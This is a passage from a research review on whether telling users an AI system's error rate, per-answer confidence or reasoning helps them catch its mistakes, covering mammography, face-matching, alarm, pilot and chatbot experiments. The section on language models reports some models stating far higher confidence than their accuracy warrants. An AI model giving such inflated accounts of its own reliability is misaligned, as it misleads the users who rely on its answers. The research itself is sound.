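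Earlier experiments that Du and colleagues review mostly fit this result. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people roughly how often an automatic system would correct a fault (its hit rate) and found no sign that this helped. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a device that identified soldiers. It was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" might be a friend, an enemy or neutral. People who learned how reliable the "unknown" label was relied on the device more appropriately. But predictive information doesn't always help. In a simulated sonar task, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) added rings that indicated how likely each echo was to be a target, and people became no better at telling targets from noise.

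Given these findings, the mammogram experiment looks more like evidence against disclosing hit rates than against disclosing error rates in general. To test this directly, researchers could tell one group that the aid marks 83% of cancers, and tell another that 17% of its boxes are right and that 99% of unmarked mammograms are healthy.

A practical drawback of predictive values is that they change from place to place. The maker of an aid can measure its hit rate once and expect roughly the same rate in hospitals with similar patients and equipment, but it can't give a single positive predictive value for both a screening programme, where cancer is rare, and a specialist clinic, where many patients have it.

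### When the stated accuracy is false

Kokje and colleagues varied a system's stated accuracy while keeping the system the same, whereas the mammogram experiment compared knowing a figure with not knowing it. Ninety-four people, recruited from German universities, judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. They worked alone in one block and saw a face-recognition system's answers in the other three, with its accuracy given as 95%, 70% or unknown. Participants believed they were seeing different systems, but all the answers came from one system, which was right about 93% of the time in each of those three blocks.

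People were about as accurate with the "70%" system as with the "95%" one, although they should have followed it much less if they relied on a system according to its stated accuracy. They did significantly better than on their own when the stated accuracy was 95% or unknown, and the improvement fell just short of significance when it was 70%, but the three labels did not differ significantly from each other. Kokje and colleagues' regression implies the following rates for a typical participant and a typical pair.

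| Stated accuracy | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

The differences in the right-hand column were not statistically significant. But the system gave wrong answers on only 14 pairs, three or four per block, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the label.

Even if the differences are real, the lower figure would not have improved people's results, because a little extra suspicion of a system this accurate causes more errors than it prevents. Over all 192 pairs, someone who believed "70%" instead of "95%" would get about one more pair right among the 14 where the system was wrong, but nearly two more wrong among the 178 where it was right.

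The labels may have had so little effect because participants could judge many of the pairs themselves. Someone who sees the "70%" system agree with her on one easy pair after another has reason to doubt the label. Kokje and colleagues describe a supporting experiment by Carragher and Hancock (2023), which used two face-matching systems that actually differed in accuracy and told only half of the participants how accurate they were. Both groups relied more on the better system, and they performed about equally well.

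On average, people who had the system's help still did no better than the system alone. They accepted some of its wrong answers and rejected some of its right ones, and no label corrected both kinds of mistake.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

An error rate of 20% and an accuracy of 80% describe the same performance, but people may react to them differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect. For example, people rate a medical treatment as more effective when told that it succeeds half the time than when told that it fails half the time.

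In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this with 175 university students. The students played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples, and the students then classified another 25 without it. Beforehand, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither.

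The AI was wrong about all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right about the other fifty. Its true error rate was therefore 16.7%, which Vicente and Matute rounded to 20%. The first two columns below give the students' errors on the 40/60 samples, and the last gives the overall error rate they estimated for the AI after finishing.

| What the students read | Errors with the AI's wrong advice | Errors after the AI was switched off | Estimated AI error rate |
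|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the error rate. The averages are consistent with this, but the two framings did not differ significantly at any stage. The only significant difference between groups came in the second half of the work with the AI, when students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who had read no figure. The experiment gives some support for disclosing a figure but hardly any for preferring one wording.

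Other studies of wording have had mixed results. According to Vicente and Matute, Kim and Song compared the same two framings in a task about surviving in a desert. People who saw either figure trusted the AI less and accepted less of its advice than people who saw no figure, and the wording made no difference. Lacson and colleagues found that the wording changed how much people used an aid for spotting a letter among other letters.

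The students who had read no figure estimated the error rate most accurately, yet they followed the most wrong advice, so overestimating the AI was apparently not the reason. Perhaps the figure helped by reminding students to look at the sample before accepting the answer. It did not make them reject more of the AI's correct advice, probably because they could see the right answer for themselves when they looked.

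People may need only a reminder that a system can be wrong, without a figure for how often. In a second experiment, Vicente and Matute warned some of the 198 participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. People who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the samples where the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for people who didn't. In a simulated hiring task, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023, *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*) found that people who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, and people who checked more chose more suitable applicants. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not increase checking.

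The general warning was less effective when Vicente and Matute tried it again. Their third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that did the whole task without the AI. As before, the AI was wrong about one type of sample.

| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on all 60 samples | Errors on the same type after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a warning | 32% | 6% | 15% |
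| AI without a warning | 35% | 7% | 24% |
| No AI | 4% | 3% | 6% |

While the AI was on, the warning made almost no difference. After the AI was switched off, people who had worked with it without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, so they seem to have picked up its bias. People who had read the warning did not differ significantly from those who had never used the AI. This is only weak evidence for Vicente and Matute's view that the warning protected people from acquiring the bias, because the groups with and without the warning didn't differ significantly from each other either.

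The students in the first experiment learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, but not how often people are wrong without it. The group without the AI shows that people make errors on only about 3% of these samples, so the best policy was to ignore the AI. A person can't tell whether an aid is worth using from its error rate alone, because she also needs to know how often she would be wrong without it.

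### Examples and known weaknesses

Instead of giving a percentage, a developer could show new users examples of good and bad output, or describe the conditions in which the system fails, as in Lyons's warning that a rescue robot's sensors work less well in mountains.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested both on 418 people in the UK. Participants saw an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each included a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable this prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it most. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

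The groups received different introductions before they began. The first saw no examples. The second saw two examples in which the AI was confident, the third saw two in which it was not, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

It made no difference to people's trust whether the examples showed the AI at its most or least confident. But people who had read the description of the weakness trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples, at 73 compared with 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the calorie study by Mehrotra and colleagues, an assistant's openness about biased data also seemed to work by increasing trust. A developer who discloses a weakness to make users more careful may therefore make them less careful.

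Ventura and colleagues didn't ask participants to accept or reject the predictions, so we can't tell whether the people who knew about the weakness would have caught more errors. Participants also barely distinguished between their trust in a prediction and their estimate of its accuracy, and the two ratings had a correlation of .87.

Ventura and colleagues also compared the effect of the introduction with that of the cases people saw. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 photographs, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between a person's trust and the AI's performance on the set that person saw. The set explained about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction added only about 3%. They conclude that the cases mattered more than what people had learned beforehand.

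That comparison exaggerates the role of experience because the AI's performance is part of the measure, so the gap would vary from set to set even if everyone gave the same ratings. In the trust ratings alone, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added nearly as much, 5.4%. People's trust also didn't become better calibrated as they worked through the photographs. They never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The people who matched faces, by contrast, could often see for themselves whether the system was right.

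### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes disclosure a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and medicine. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy and its metrics.

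The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

These rules cover more than the single figure that most of the experiments gave users. A provider that knew its system was wrong about 11% of faces in one group and 3% in another would have reason to give both rates, and the system's sensitivity to blurred photographs would count as a known circumstance. As Vicente and Matute note, Article 14 of the Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limitations and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The experiments give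 little reason to think that a percentage or a warning alone would achieve this.

The Act doesn't prescribe one accuracy metric for every use. The instructions go to the organisation that deploys the system, which may not pass them on to the person using it. Giving them to the deployer could be useful, though. The maker of a mammogram aid could give a hospital the aid's hit rate and correct rejection rate. The hospital knows how many of its patients turn out to have cancer, so it could calculate how often a box is right and tell its radiologists.

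## Does a confidence statement on each answer help users catch errors?

A radiologist may know that 17% of the boxes drawn by an AI aid mark a cancer, but she still can't tell which ones do. A confidence statement for each box, such as "70%" or "high", could help her because it varies from one box to the next.

Case confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that seven in ten of the recommendations marked "70%" are correct. It discriminates if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A ship's aid that is right 75% of the time could mark every recommendation "75%". This would be perfectly calibrated, but the navigator would learn no more from it than from the overall error rate. Another aid might mark all its right recommendations "99%" and all its wrong ones "95%". The 95% would be far too high, since that advice is always wrong, but a navigator who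 noticed the pattern could catch every error.

### When should a label change the decision?

Even labels that are calibrated and discriminate may not change what a user should do. Suppose an aid chooses between two options, such as left and right, and marks half of its recommendations "high confidence" and half "low confidence". The user can't judge the cases herself, so she can only accept a recommendation or do the opposite. If high means 90% right and low means 60% right, as in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, she will be right 75% of the time by accepting everything. Reversing the low-confidence advice would be worse, because that advice is still right more often than not. If low confidence instead meant 25% right, and high meant 89%, reversing the low-confidence advice would give

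0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 82%

| What the labels mean | Accept everything | Accept high, reverse low |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% right | 75% | 65% |
| 89% and 25% right | 57% | 82% |

When users choose between two options, a confidence label changes the best decision only if it marks advice that is more likely wrong than right. This explains some of the disagreement between studies. Neither Tatasciore and colleagues nor Pharmer and colleagues found an overall benefit from confidence information, but even the least reliable advice in their experiments was right about 60% of the time.

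A user who can judge cases herself may gain from a label above 50%. If the navigator is right 70% of the time on her own, she could accept the 90% recommendations and decide the 60% ones herself, for an average of 80%. If she is right only 55% of the time, she would do better to accept every recommendation. The 80% average assumes she is still right 70% of the time in the low-confidence cases, but cases that are hard for an aid are often hard for people too.

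### Graded alarms

Some alarm systems grade their alerts, for example with a red light for a probable fault and a yellow one for a possible fault. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested such alerts on 44 students who ran quality control in a simulated chemical plant. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each of 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty, while they also calculated orders for chemicals. They couldn't inspect the containers, so the alarm system was their only guide.

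Three groups of students used systems that each flagged 68 containers but graded the alerts differently. The students learned beforehand how often each kind of alert was right. They lost the same number of points for an unnecessary repair as for a missed fault.

| System | Alert | Alerts that were right | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | "Too high" | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two grades | "Too high" | 88% | 16 of 16 |
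| | "Potentially too high" | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three grades | "Too high" | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | "Probably too high" | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | "Potentially too high" | 18% | 1 of 34 |

These rates imply about 35 wrong decisions about alerts with one grade, 22 with two and 18 with three. The two-grade system resembles the second row of the earlier calculation, since one label is far above 50% and the other far below it. With one grade, the best policy was to ignore every alert, which would miss about 29 faults. With two, a student who acted on the red alerts and ignored the rest would make about 17 wrong decisions.

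The third grade could not have improved on that policy, because the new middle alert was right exactly half the time. The extra grade helped real students because they almost stopped acting on the weakest alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that the students treated the weakest alerts like a green light. If so, a simpler system with a higher threshold might have worked as well.

The students did better with graded alerts because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They missed about as many faults as they did without graded alerts, and a missed fault is usually the more dangerous error. If a missed fault were three times as bad as an unnecessary repair, the best choice would be to act on any alert with more than a 25% chance of being right. That includes both the warnings (29%) and the alarms (88%), which is the same as acting on every alert from the one-grade system, so the grades would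 not change the best decision.

Graded alerts don't always help. In a dissertation on alarms for nearby air traffic, Colcombe found that frequent false alarms made people worse at their other tasks, and that adding a middle grade of alert did not make up for this.

### Pilots and dots

Besides any alarm, pilots can see how the aircraft responds. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen also saw a display of its confidence, updated throughout the flight.

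The pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. The two-label calculation leaves out this benefit because it treats every decision as final. A pilot who follows low-confidence advice and finds the aircraft still losing lift has good reason to suspect that the advice was wrong.

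The display also had a drawback. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, many of the pilots reported that they always rejected low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was right. This rule works if low-confidence advice is right 25% of the time, but not if it is right 60% of the time.

Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017) found no benefit from showing confidence in each answer in a simpler task. People judged whether images made of random blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The split was about 52 to 48, so the images were hard to judge by eye. An aid gave the right answer 93% of the time. One group saw the aid's answer with a rating of how strong its evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14", and knew that a higher rating meant the answer was more likely to be right. Another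 group saw only the answer.

The aid raised people's sensitivity, here their ability to tell blue images from orange ones, by 0.48 with the ratings and 0.55 without them, a negligible difference. A third group saw the ratings and also won or lost points on every image. Their sensitivity rose by 0.58, so a lack of incentive doesn't seem to explain the result.

The ratings contained plenty of information. Bartlett and McCarley drew the aid's evidence from a normal curve centred on 1.5 for orange images and on −1.5 for blue ones, with a standard deviation of 1. An answer with rating r was therefore right with probability

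P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3r))

This gives 57% for a rating of 0.1, 82% for 0.5 and over 99% for 2.14. Only about 14% of the ratings were below 0.5, but these accompanied about two-thirds of the aid's errors.

| How the person uses the aid | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 84% |
| As participants actually used it, with ratings | 90% |
| Accepts every answer | 93% |
| Accepts ratings of 0.5 or more, and judges the rest alone | about 95% |

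The last row is calculated from the formula and people's accuracy without the aid. It works because the aid's evidence didn't depend on how hard an image looked, so people judged images with low ratings as accurately as any others. Most of the loss came from rejecting good advice. Participants would have gained three points by accepting all the advice, and about two more by using the ratings well.

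People may have found a figure like 2.14 hard to interpret. Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tested this in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* by expressing the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, as a confidence rating, in words, and in words with a graphic. People did about equally well with all four formats.

The students in the alarm study could decide once how to respond to each colour and stick to that. Participants in the dot experiments had to weigh the aid's confidence against their own impression of each image, which was probably harder. This difference in the tasks may matter as much as the difference in the labels.

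### Inputs a classifier has never seen

Low confidence can mean that a case is a difficult example of something familiar, or that it is unlike anything in the system's training data. But a conventional image classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a squirrel as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. Some newer classifiers give low confidence for unfamiliar inputs as well as for likely errors.

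*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people did better and decided faster with this newer kind of classifier. People did worst with a classifier that made many errors but reported high confidence, so it gave no sign of which answers needed correcting.

In their own experiment, Harris and colleagues gave 130 people 18 seconds per page to check a classifier's labels on pages of 15 photographs. The classifier made five errors on each page, and a yellow border marked all of them as low-confidence. For half of the participants, the errors were cats labelled as dogs or the reverse. For the others, they were squirrels and other small mammals labelled as cats or dogs. Participants could change any label to "cat", "dog" or "other".

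Harris and colleagues expected people to do better when the errors were on unfamiliar animals, because these errors are understandable and users would want low confidence there. Participants who saw these errors responded faster and said they better understood how the classifier worked, but they corrected fewer errors. They also didn't rate the classifier's performance more highly or say they were more willing to rely on it.

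The charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring study had a similar effect. People who saw them felt they understood the algorithm better but stayed closer to its wrong ratings. Both groups in Harris and colleagues' experiment saw the yellow borders, so the results can't show how many errors people would have caught without them.

A confidence label might be more useful if it distinguished between two kinds of low confidence. If the classifier is unsure whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, its answer is still some evidence. If the photograph shows neither, the user should disregard the answer, and "not like the training images" would give her a better reason to do so than "55%".

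### How well does a language model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence in an answer. They can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence, for example as "80%" or "highly likely".

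Chatbot users usually see only the model's words, not the probabilities behind them. A stated confidence percentage is also generated text, so it may not match those probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research suggesting that models produce such figures by imitating how people express confidence in the training text. It also cites an extensive early study that found the figures were too high.

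Recent models vary widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested leading models on multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Two models scored better than the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, scoring 0.103, and was consistently underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

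*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a more serious problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The model stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all of its answers had confidence between 90% and 100%, so even a user who learned to subtract 16 points would have little idea which ones to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated in the easier version of the test and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

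Confidence statements can also be far off on average and still be useful for ranking answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a leading model 87 open research problems in mathematics. Its stated confidence of solving each problem averaged 62%, but it solved only 10% of them. Still, for a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the chance that the solved one had the higher stated confidence was about 71%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

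The model's Brier score was 0.35. Stating 10% for every problem would have improved the score to about 0.09 and made the model's confidence almost perfectly calibrated, but a mathematician could not have used those figures to choose which attempts to read first. The model solved only nine problems, so the 71% is a rough estimate.

Small models do worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

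A language model's internal state may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. This state is a long list of numbers, computed as the model answers a question, that researchers can search for patterns. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one pattern that tracked the model's accuracy well and another, almost unrelated, that tracked its stated confidence. Adjusting the internal state so that the stated confidence followed the accuracy pattern made that confidence much better calibrated. A developer could make this adjustment, but a user who can only ask the model how sure it is could not.

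### How people read an answer's wording and length

When a chatbot gives no confidence figure, people infer one from how the answer sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far these inferences differ from the model's own probabilities. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants couldn't have answered many of the questions alone because they were too specialised.

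Steyvers and colleagues compared people with the models in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference between people and models in how closely confidence matches accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's example, the model assigns a probability of 46% to its answer, but the explanation sounds so assured that the reader puts the chance that it is correct at 95%.

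With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may have increased this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the full range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who expected a chatbot's normal accuracy would have been too optimistic even if they read every explanation sensibly. The choice of questions can't explain the discrimination gap, though, because being too optimistic about all answers doesn't affect how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones.

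In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used explanations of three lengths, with opening wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People had more confidence in longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal probability.

So people can use verbal hedges if the hedges are informative. In this experiment, the hedges were informative because the researchers chose the wording to match the model's probabilities. The same wording would be useless or harmful from a model that hedged at random.

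The phrasing matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty was less effective. Although both phrases contain the same information, readers may take the first-person one as a comment on that particular answer and the impersonal one as a general disclaimer. People also differ a good deal in how they interpret phrases such as "very confident".

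### What people make of a percentage

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, although it seems less vague than words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

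Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American chatbot users one exchange about house plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, given as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence with sources.

| What varied | Average rating of the answer's accuracy (1 to 5) |
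|---|---|
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |

The confidence labels changed people's ratings very little, about as much as whether the answer was right. Even answers labelled low confidence were rated, on average, well above the middle of the scale. Because Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence equally to right and wrong answers, the experiment can't show whether accurate labels would help people catch errors. It does suggest that people would respond weakly to such labels, at least when they first see them and have nothing at stake.

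Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. But they lost more trust in a chatbot that had been wrong with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers prefer cautious labels. This would protect the chatbot's reputation, but if most low-confidence answers were right, users would have less reason to check them.

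For most questions people ask a chatbot, users can't correct a low-confidence answer by switching to the opposite one, as they could in the two-option calculation. Someone who learns that a stated drug dose is probably wrong still has to look up the right one, so the label helps only if it leads her to check and she can find a better answer.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with advice from a language model that was right on four. Participants could open links in the model's answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no confidence information. A second saw the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer, a third saw its stated uncertainty about each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted according to the model's token probabilities.

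| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The score for the model's whole answer made them less confident in their own answers without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Highlighting individual words made them agree with the model more often overall.

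People who saw the uncertainty of each step opened fewer links and searched the web less than people who were not shown it, but they caught no more errors. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for participants to judge the answer from it. Participants seem to have relied on the display instead of checking the answer themselves.

The confidence scores may have been too poor to help. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers with reliable scores, because they wanted to reproduce what users of current systems would see, and they note that such scores are often too high for wrong answers. The experiment is therefore evidence against displaying whatever confidence a model states. Researchers could test whether people would use better scores by repeating the experiment with scores already shown to separate right answers from wrong ones.

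## Do the three kinds of information work better together, and for whom?

A confidence label can give a navigator a reason to check an aid's recommendation, but it doesn't help her find what is wrong with it. The aid's reasons and data may reveal the mistake, but only if she looks at them. Having both might therefore help her more than the sum of their separate benefits. Those benefits could also overlap, because a navigator who has already found the mistake gains nothing from learning that the aid was unsure.

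Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 25 are wrong. It marks 50 as high confidence, of which 5 are wrong, and 50 as low confidence, of which 20 are wrong. The navigator has time to examine 50 of the 100. She catches 80% of the errors she examines if she can see the aid's data, and none if she can't.

| Errors caught, of 25 | No confidence labels | Confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data hidden | 0 | 0 |
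| Data shown | 10 | 16 |

Without labels, she examines 50 recommendations at random. They contain 12.5 errors on average, and she catches 10. With labels, she examines the low-confidence half and catches 16 of its 20 errors. The labels help her only if she also has the data. If she had time to examine all 100 recommendations, she would catch 20 errors with or without labels.

### What a stacked experiment can't separate

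An experiment that fills all four cells of such a table has a factorial design. It shows what each kind of information does alone and whether the effect of one depends on the other. This dependence is called an interaction, and here it is

(both − data only) − (labels only − neither) = (16 − 10) − (0 − 0) = 6 errors

Most experiments based on the SAT model have instead used a stacked design, in which each display adds information to the previous one. With this aid, a stacked experiment might compare the bare recommendation (0 errors caught), the recommendation with data (10), and the recommendation with data and labels (16). The researchers would conclude that labels help users catch six more errors, and could easily miss that labels don't help without the data. If they had added the labels first, the results would have been 0, 0 and 16, and all 16 catches would have seemed due to the data.

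When each display adds another kind of information to the one before, the displays also differ in how much they show. If users do worse with the last display, the information it adds may be harmful, or there may be too much to read.

A full factorial study of goal, mechanism and error information is hard to run because it needs eight displays, one for each combination, and a decision aid can't easily leave out the proposed action.

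### Adding one level at a time

Two studies of an agent that planned routes for unmanned vehicles have done much to support the idea that more transparency is better. In both, college students reviewed the agent's plans and chose which to carry out. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Mercado et al., 2016) compared three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also added projected outcomes and uncertainty. Students were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they used the third display. They also trusted the agent more, without taking longer or finding the work harder.

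That result could come from the projections, the uncertainty, or having either one alongside the reasons. Stowers and colleagues (2020) separated some of these possibilities by starting with the plan and reasons, then adding projections, then uncertainty. Students again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to respond. Since every student saw the reasons, the study can't show whether uncertainty would have helped without them.

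In the study of the robotic mule, projections raised both trust and understanding, but adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Every participant used all four displays in varying order, so people may have applied what they learned from a fuller display to a sparser one.

An earlier experiment with the same simulated robot avoided this problem by giving each display to a different group. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor the robot, 15 with each display. The first group saw the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second also saw zones where the surroundings could help or harm the robot, such as difficult ground. The third saw all this plus the robot's projected resources and which zones were uncertain.

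| Display | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Status and surroundings | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Status, surroundings, projections and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Trust rose only in the second group, and the difference between the groups' changes in trust was just significant (p = .045). This is weak evidence that reasons build trust and projections undo it. The second and third groups ended with almost the same trust, and their changes differed mainly because the third group had started about four points higher. Comparisons between individual groups were not significant, and a second trust questionnaire did not show the same pattern.

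Boyce and colleagues said the second display contained reasoning information, but its zones showed what the robot might run into, so students still had to work out how this affected its decisions. To test their situation awareness, students were also asked why the robot had lost resources, but only the second and third groups could see the hazards that explained the losses. The first group got 31% right, the second 86% and the third 79%. On questions that every group could answer, the averages were nearly identical, at 78%, 78% and 76%.

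More information can also cancel a benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as "1 hour". The report's age helps people judge whether the advice might be wrong, so showing it is close to adding error information to a reason.

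When participants knew only about hazards on the current route, seeing the reason made them less complacent, but adding the report's age removed this benefit. Wright and colleagues suspect that people found the age ambiguous, which is plausible, since a fog report from an hour ago might still be accurate. No group saw the age without the reason, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the age was unhelpful by itself or only when combined with the reason.

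### Crossing reasons with confidence

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the closest thing to a factorial test of mechanism and error information. In each mission, students had up to 25 seconds to decide whether to send the vehicle recommended by an automated aid, which was right 75% of the time. Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with a sparser display and 100 with a fuller one that added the aid's calculations and projected effects.

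For 67 of the students, each recommendation also came with a confidence level, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. The other 64 saw no confidence information. After each mission, all the students learned whether the aid and their own choice had been right.

The confidence information had no overall effect on any outcome. The students who saw it did use it, though, as the last column shows.

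| Outcome | Fuller display compared with sparser | "Somewhat" compared with "highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hit rate) | Higher | Lower |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | No difference | Higher |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher | No difference |
| Inclination to agree | Higher | Lower |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter | Longer |
| Workload | Lower | Higher |
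| Trust | Higher | Not compared |

The fuller display helped students accept correct advice and made them faster, but it didn't help them catch more of the aid's errors. The labels made students more suspicious of half the recommendations and less suspicious of the other half, and these shifts roughly cancelled out.

The researchers had expected a low-confidence label to prompt students to study the fuller display, so that the two would work better together. They found no interaction for correct rejections or sensitivity. The interaction for hit rates was borderline (p = .05) and in the opposite direction. The fuller display raised hit rates by 0.70 standard deviations without confidence information and by 0.57 with it, so the two kinds of information may overlap slightly.

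The labels do seem to have changed how hard students worked. With the sparser display, students found low-confidence missions more demanding than high-confidence ones by 0.13 standard deviations. With the fuller display the difference was 0.25, and this interaction was significant. Students may have examined the calculations more closely when the aid's confidence was low, but they didn't get any better at telling right advice from wrong.

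Nor was there much for the labels to add. Suppose a user can tell right advice from wrong with sensitivity d′, and adjusts her readiness to accept it perfectly to the chance p that it is right. Her accuracy is then

p × Φ(d′/2 + s) + (1 − p) × Φ(d′/2 − s), where s = ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

and Φ converts a position on the normal curve into the share of the curve below it. Without labels, p is 0.75 for every recommendation. With labels, it is 0.90 for half of them and 0.60 for the rest.

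| The user's sensitivity | Correct without labels | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 77.7% | 80.3% |
| d′ = 2 | 87.3% | 88.8% |

Even if used perfectly, these labels would add only 2.6 points for the less sensitive user and 1.5 for the more sensitive one. So if a fuller display raises sensitivity, the labels would add less. An experiment with about 65 people per group has a good chance of detecting differences of half a standard deviation or more, but it could easily miss effects this small.

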